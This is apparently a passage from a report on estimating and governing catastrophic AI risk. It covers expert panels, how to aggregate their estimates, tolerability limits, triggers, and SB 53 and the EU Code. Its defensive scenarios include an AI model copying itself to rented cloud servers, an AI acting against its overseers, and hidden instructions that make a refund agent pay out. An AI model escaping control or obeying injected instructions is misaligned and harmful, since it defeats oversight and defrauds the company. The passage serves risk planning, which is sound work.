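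In the version proposed for AI, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates the catastrophe's probability and cost. The agency combines their figures with data on real events, publishes the result and writes the next story.

Part of the case for this is that it brings more threats into the calculation. If a threat strikes λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. Suppose that an analyst who looks only at past events would notice the threat with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by

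(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With λ at 0.02, ξ at $200 million and π at 0.25, the shortfall is $3 million a year.

The case for using separate people is that underwriters who did not invent a story can read it sceptically and give a terrifying but far-fetched one a probability close to zero. This is plausible, but Carpenter and colleagues assume it in their mathematics without testing it on people. They also work through the opposite case, in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers and a regulator blocks a technology because of an inflated estimate. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the procedure, since it asked insurers for losses, not probabilities. Despite this limited evidence, separating the roles seems worthwhile because it takes little extra effort.

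### A combined sequence

A company can combine the two approaches in four steps, shown here for the AI agent that changes customers' details and pays refunds.

1. **Insiders generate scenarios.** In a premortem, staff describe how a fraudster could take over accounts through the agent. The facilitator turns the story into a question that events can settle. Carpenter and colleagues want such stories to include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster, which also gives the company something to rehearse.
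2. **Outsiders estimate them.** A panel estimates the probability and the loss. Its first round includes an open question about threats the staff overlooked. Staff answer factual questions but do not suggest figures.
3. **Insiders test the response.** The panel may have assumed that staff could switch off the agent within ten minutes. If a drill takes 40 minutes and money would leave at a steady rate, the loss would be four times as large as the panel assumed, and the organisers should ask it for a new estimate.
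4. **Both repeat when the evidence changes.** The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that a fixed calendar is not enough. They wanted events to prompt updates, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an assumption.

The fourth step is easy to neglect because an assumption can fail without anyone noticing. The company can list the panel's main assumptions, such as "staff read every refund request over $50", and assign someone to monitor each one and report when it stops being true.

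### Preparing without a probability

Organisations can begin some preparations before the panel reports. British officials put pandemic influenza at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but they did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that governments should plan around what they must be able to do in any crisis. They also note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual likelihood below one in 100,000. A low or uncertain estimate can therefore exclude an AI threat from the plans.

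Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even if officials don't know how likely this is, they can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud provider to shut the machines down. If nobody has that power, they have found a gap in the government's legal powers.

The choice of scenarios can still bias the plan. Twelve of the 15 scenarios used to draw up an American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They do this for four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Then they rate whether each government capability would help, whether officials could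 use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

The researchers' pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, which they rated themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. The ranking therefore depends on what the plan is meant to achieve, which planners have to decide even if they avoid probabilities.

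This approach also gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so it offers little help in deciding how much to spend. The company can give the night shift a password today without estimating how likely a scenario is, but it needs that estimate before it spends millions.

### Leaks, delay and lost context

A detailed scenario is partly a plan of attack, and the combined sequence involves sharing it outside the company. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could learn from published scenarios. They add that an AI system acting against its overseers might choose something the overseers had not imagined, which is a reason to keep some scenarios private. But secrecy makes it harder for organisations to learn from one another.

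Jackson and colleagues report support for sharing a risk model's general findings widely but its details only with trusted technical bodies. The company could likewise tell the whole panel how often hidden instructions make the agent pay refunds, without revealing the instructions. Two panellists could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and tell the others whether the summary is fair.

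Delay is harder to avoid. SaferAI's panel took eight weeks, and a company may have to decide within a week. The company can shorten the process by asking only about the two or three threats where the answer could change a decision, or it can launch with refunds switched off while the panel works.

The objection about context applies directly to separating scenario writing from estimation. Jackson and colleagues complain that the two are already too far apart, with analysts estimating whatever they have data for and scenario writers producing stories that no decision-maker can use. Giving a scenario to outside panellists could make this worse. For example, a panellist who doesn't know that the company froze hiring last month may assume that somebody reads the refund requests.

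The two arguments are compatible if different people do the jobs but work from the same document. That document could be a bow tie diagram, which Koessler and Schuett recommend for other purposes. The diagram has the threat in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the controls that should stop or limit it marked between them. Tying every number the panel gives to a place on the diagram makes it harder for panellists to drift towards whatever is convenient to measure. The scenario's author can answer their questions in writing, so that everyone sees the same reply.

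### When the aggregation rule decides

Suppose that a panel of five estimates the chance of a $200 million fraud through the agent at 0.4%, 0.6%, 1%, 2% and 6% a year. A safeguard that costs $1.5 million a year would halve the probability. If p is the probability without the safeguard, then

expected annual saving = 0.5 × p × $200 million

The safeguard pays for itself if p is above 1.5%. Whether it is depends on how the analyst combines the five estimates.

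| Rule | Combined estimate | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $1 million | −$0.5 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.25% | $1.25 million | −$0.25 million |
| Mean | 2% | $2 million | +$0.5 million |

For this question, the mean is best justified. If the company considers each panellist equally likely to be right, its expected loss is the average of the five expected losses, which is what the mean gives. If the highest estimate were 60%, the median would still be 1%, even though the company's expected loss would be much higher.

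But the case for buying rests on one person. The other four estimates average 1%. If the company gives the panellist who said 6% a weight of w and splits the rest equally among the others, the combined estimate is

6% × w + 1% × (1 − w)

This reaches 1.5% when w is 10%, which is half the 20% that the most worried panellist would get under equal weighting. The argument about means and medians therefore becomes a more useful one about whether that panellist deserves a weight of at least 10%.

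The company should start with that panellist's written reasons. If they show that the panellist misread the question, the company needs a new estimate. If they describe a specific flaw in the agent, an engineer can look for it. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the 6% estimate is correct, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. If the test confirms the estimate, the company buys the safeguard, which is worth $4.5 million more than it costs. Otherwise, the company doesn't buy it. Before subtracting the price of the test, the expected gain is 0.2 × $4.5 million = $0.9 million, compared with $0.5 million from buying the safeguard straight away. It is worth paying up to $400,000 for the test, provided that it is quick.

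The safeguard's effect is also an estimate. To pay for itself, the safeguard would have to cut the probability by 75% using the median, or by 37.5% using the mean. The choice between median and mean matters only if the true reduction lies between those figures. Staff may be able to refine the estimate by attacking a copy of the agent with and without the safeguard. The company might also find a cheaper version. If one cost $800,000 and cut the probability by 45%, it would reduce the expected loss by $900,000 even using the median, so the company could justify buying it without choosing between the two.

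All these calculations use expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing $200 million counts the same as a certain loss of $2 million. If losing $200 million would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to pay more than the expected saving to reduce that risk, as people do when they insure their houses. If the decision is still close, the people responsible for it should see the five estimates and the result under each rule.

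### Tolerability limits

A tolerability limit is the highest probability of a given harm that an organisation will accept, whatever it stands to gain. The panel can't supply the limit, because how much risk to accept is a question of values. Decision-makers should set it before they see the estimates and state the period it covers, since a 1% annual chance amounts to 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

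Suppose the company's limit for the $200 million fraud is 1% a year. The panel's median just meets it, while the mean is twice as high. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper estimates, but rougher figures may be enough to rank safeguards.

The company could apply this by requiring at least four of the five panellists to put the risk at or below the limit. Only three do, so it would not launch without the safeguard. With the safeguard, the estimates fall to 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%, and the agent passes. Requiring all five to agree would be more cautious but would let a single panellist block any launch with a high estimate.

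### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger ties an action to an observable event, so people don't have to predict when the event will happen. AI developers make "if-then" commitments of this kind when they promise to strengthen safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability.

Panels can help to choose triggers for action even if they are bad at predicting when events will happen. The biosecurity experts who thought that an epidemic would become five times as likely once AI matched virologists on a test mostly expected AI to do so after 2030, but it did so years earlier. A government that had used their conditional estimate to set a trigger, such as stricter screening of DNA orders once a model matched virologists on the test, would still have acted on time.

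People can dispute whether a trigger has been reached, as METR and Anthropic did over whether research had doubled in speed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. A good trigger therefore specifies the measurement, the person who reads it, the deadline, and what happens if the reading is late or disputed. For example, if the agent's fraudulent refunds exceed $50,000 in a week, the duty manager switches refunds off that day. The manager also switches them off if the weekly figure hasn't arrived by Monday noon.

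### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, and developers choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous.

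SB 53 requires only modest outside input. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They may redact trade secrets from published documents, but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

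The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describe the Code as a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), signatories with the most advanced models must set acceptable levels of risk before they release a model, and in most cases must seek independent external evaluation. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions from external evaluation, one for developers that show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for those that show they could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

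Signatories also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. A Delphi panel might well qualify, but the requirement to involve outsiders applies to evaluations of the model, so a developer could apparently satisfy it without asking anyone outside the company how likely a catastrophe is.

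Stricter rules may follow. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), no California law required developers to undergo an outside audit as of 17 November 2026. One new law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and another sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification. If verification becomes mandatory, developers may need separate firms for services and audits, since the workshop's participants thought that nobody should provide services to a developer and later audit it.
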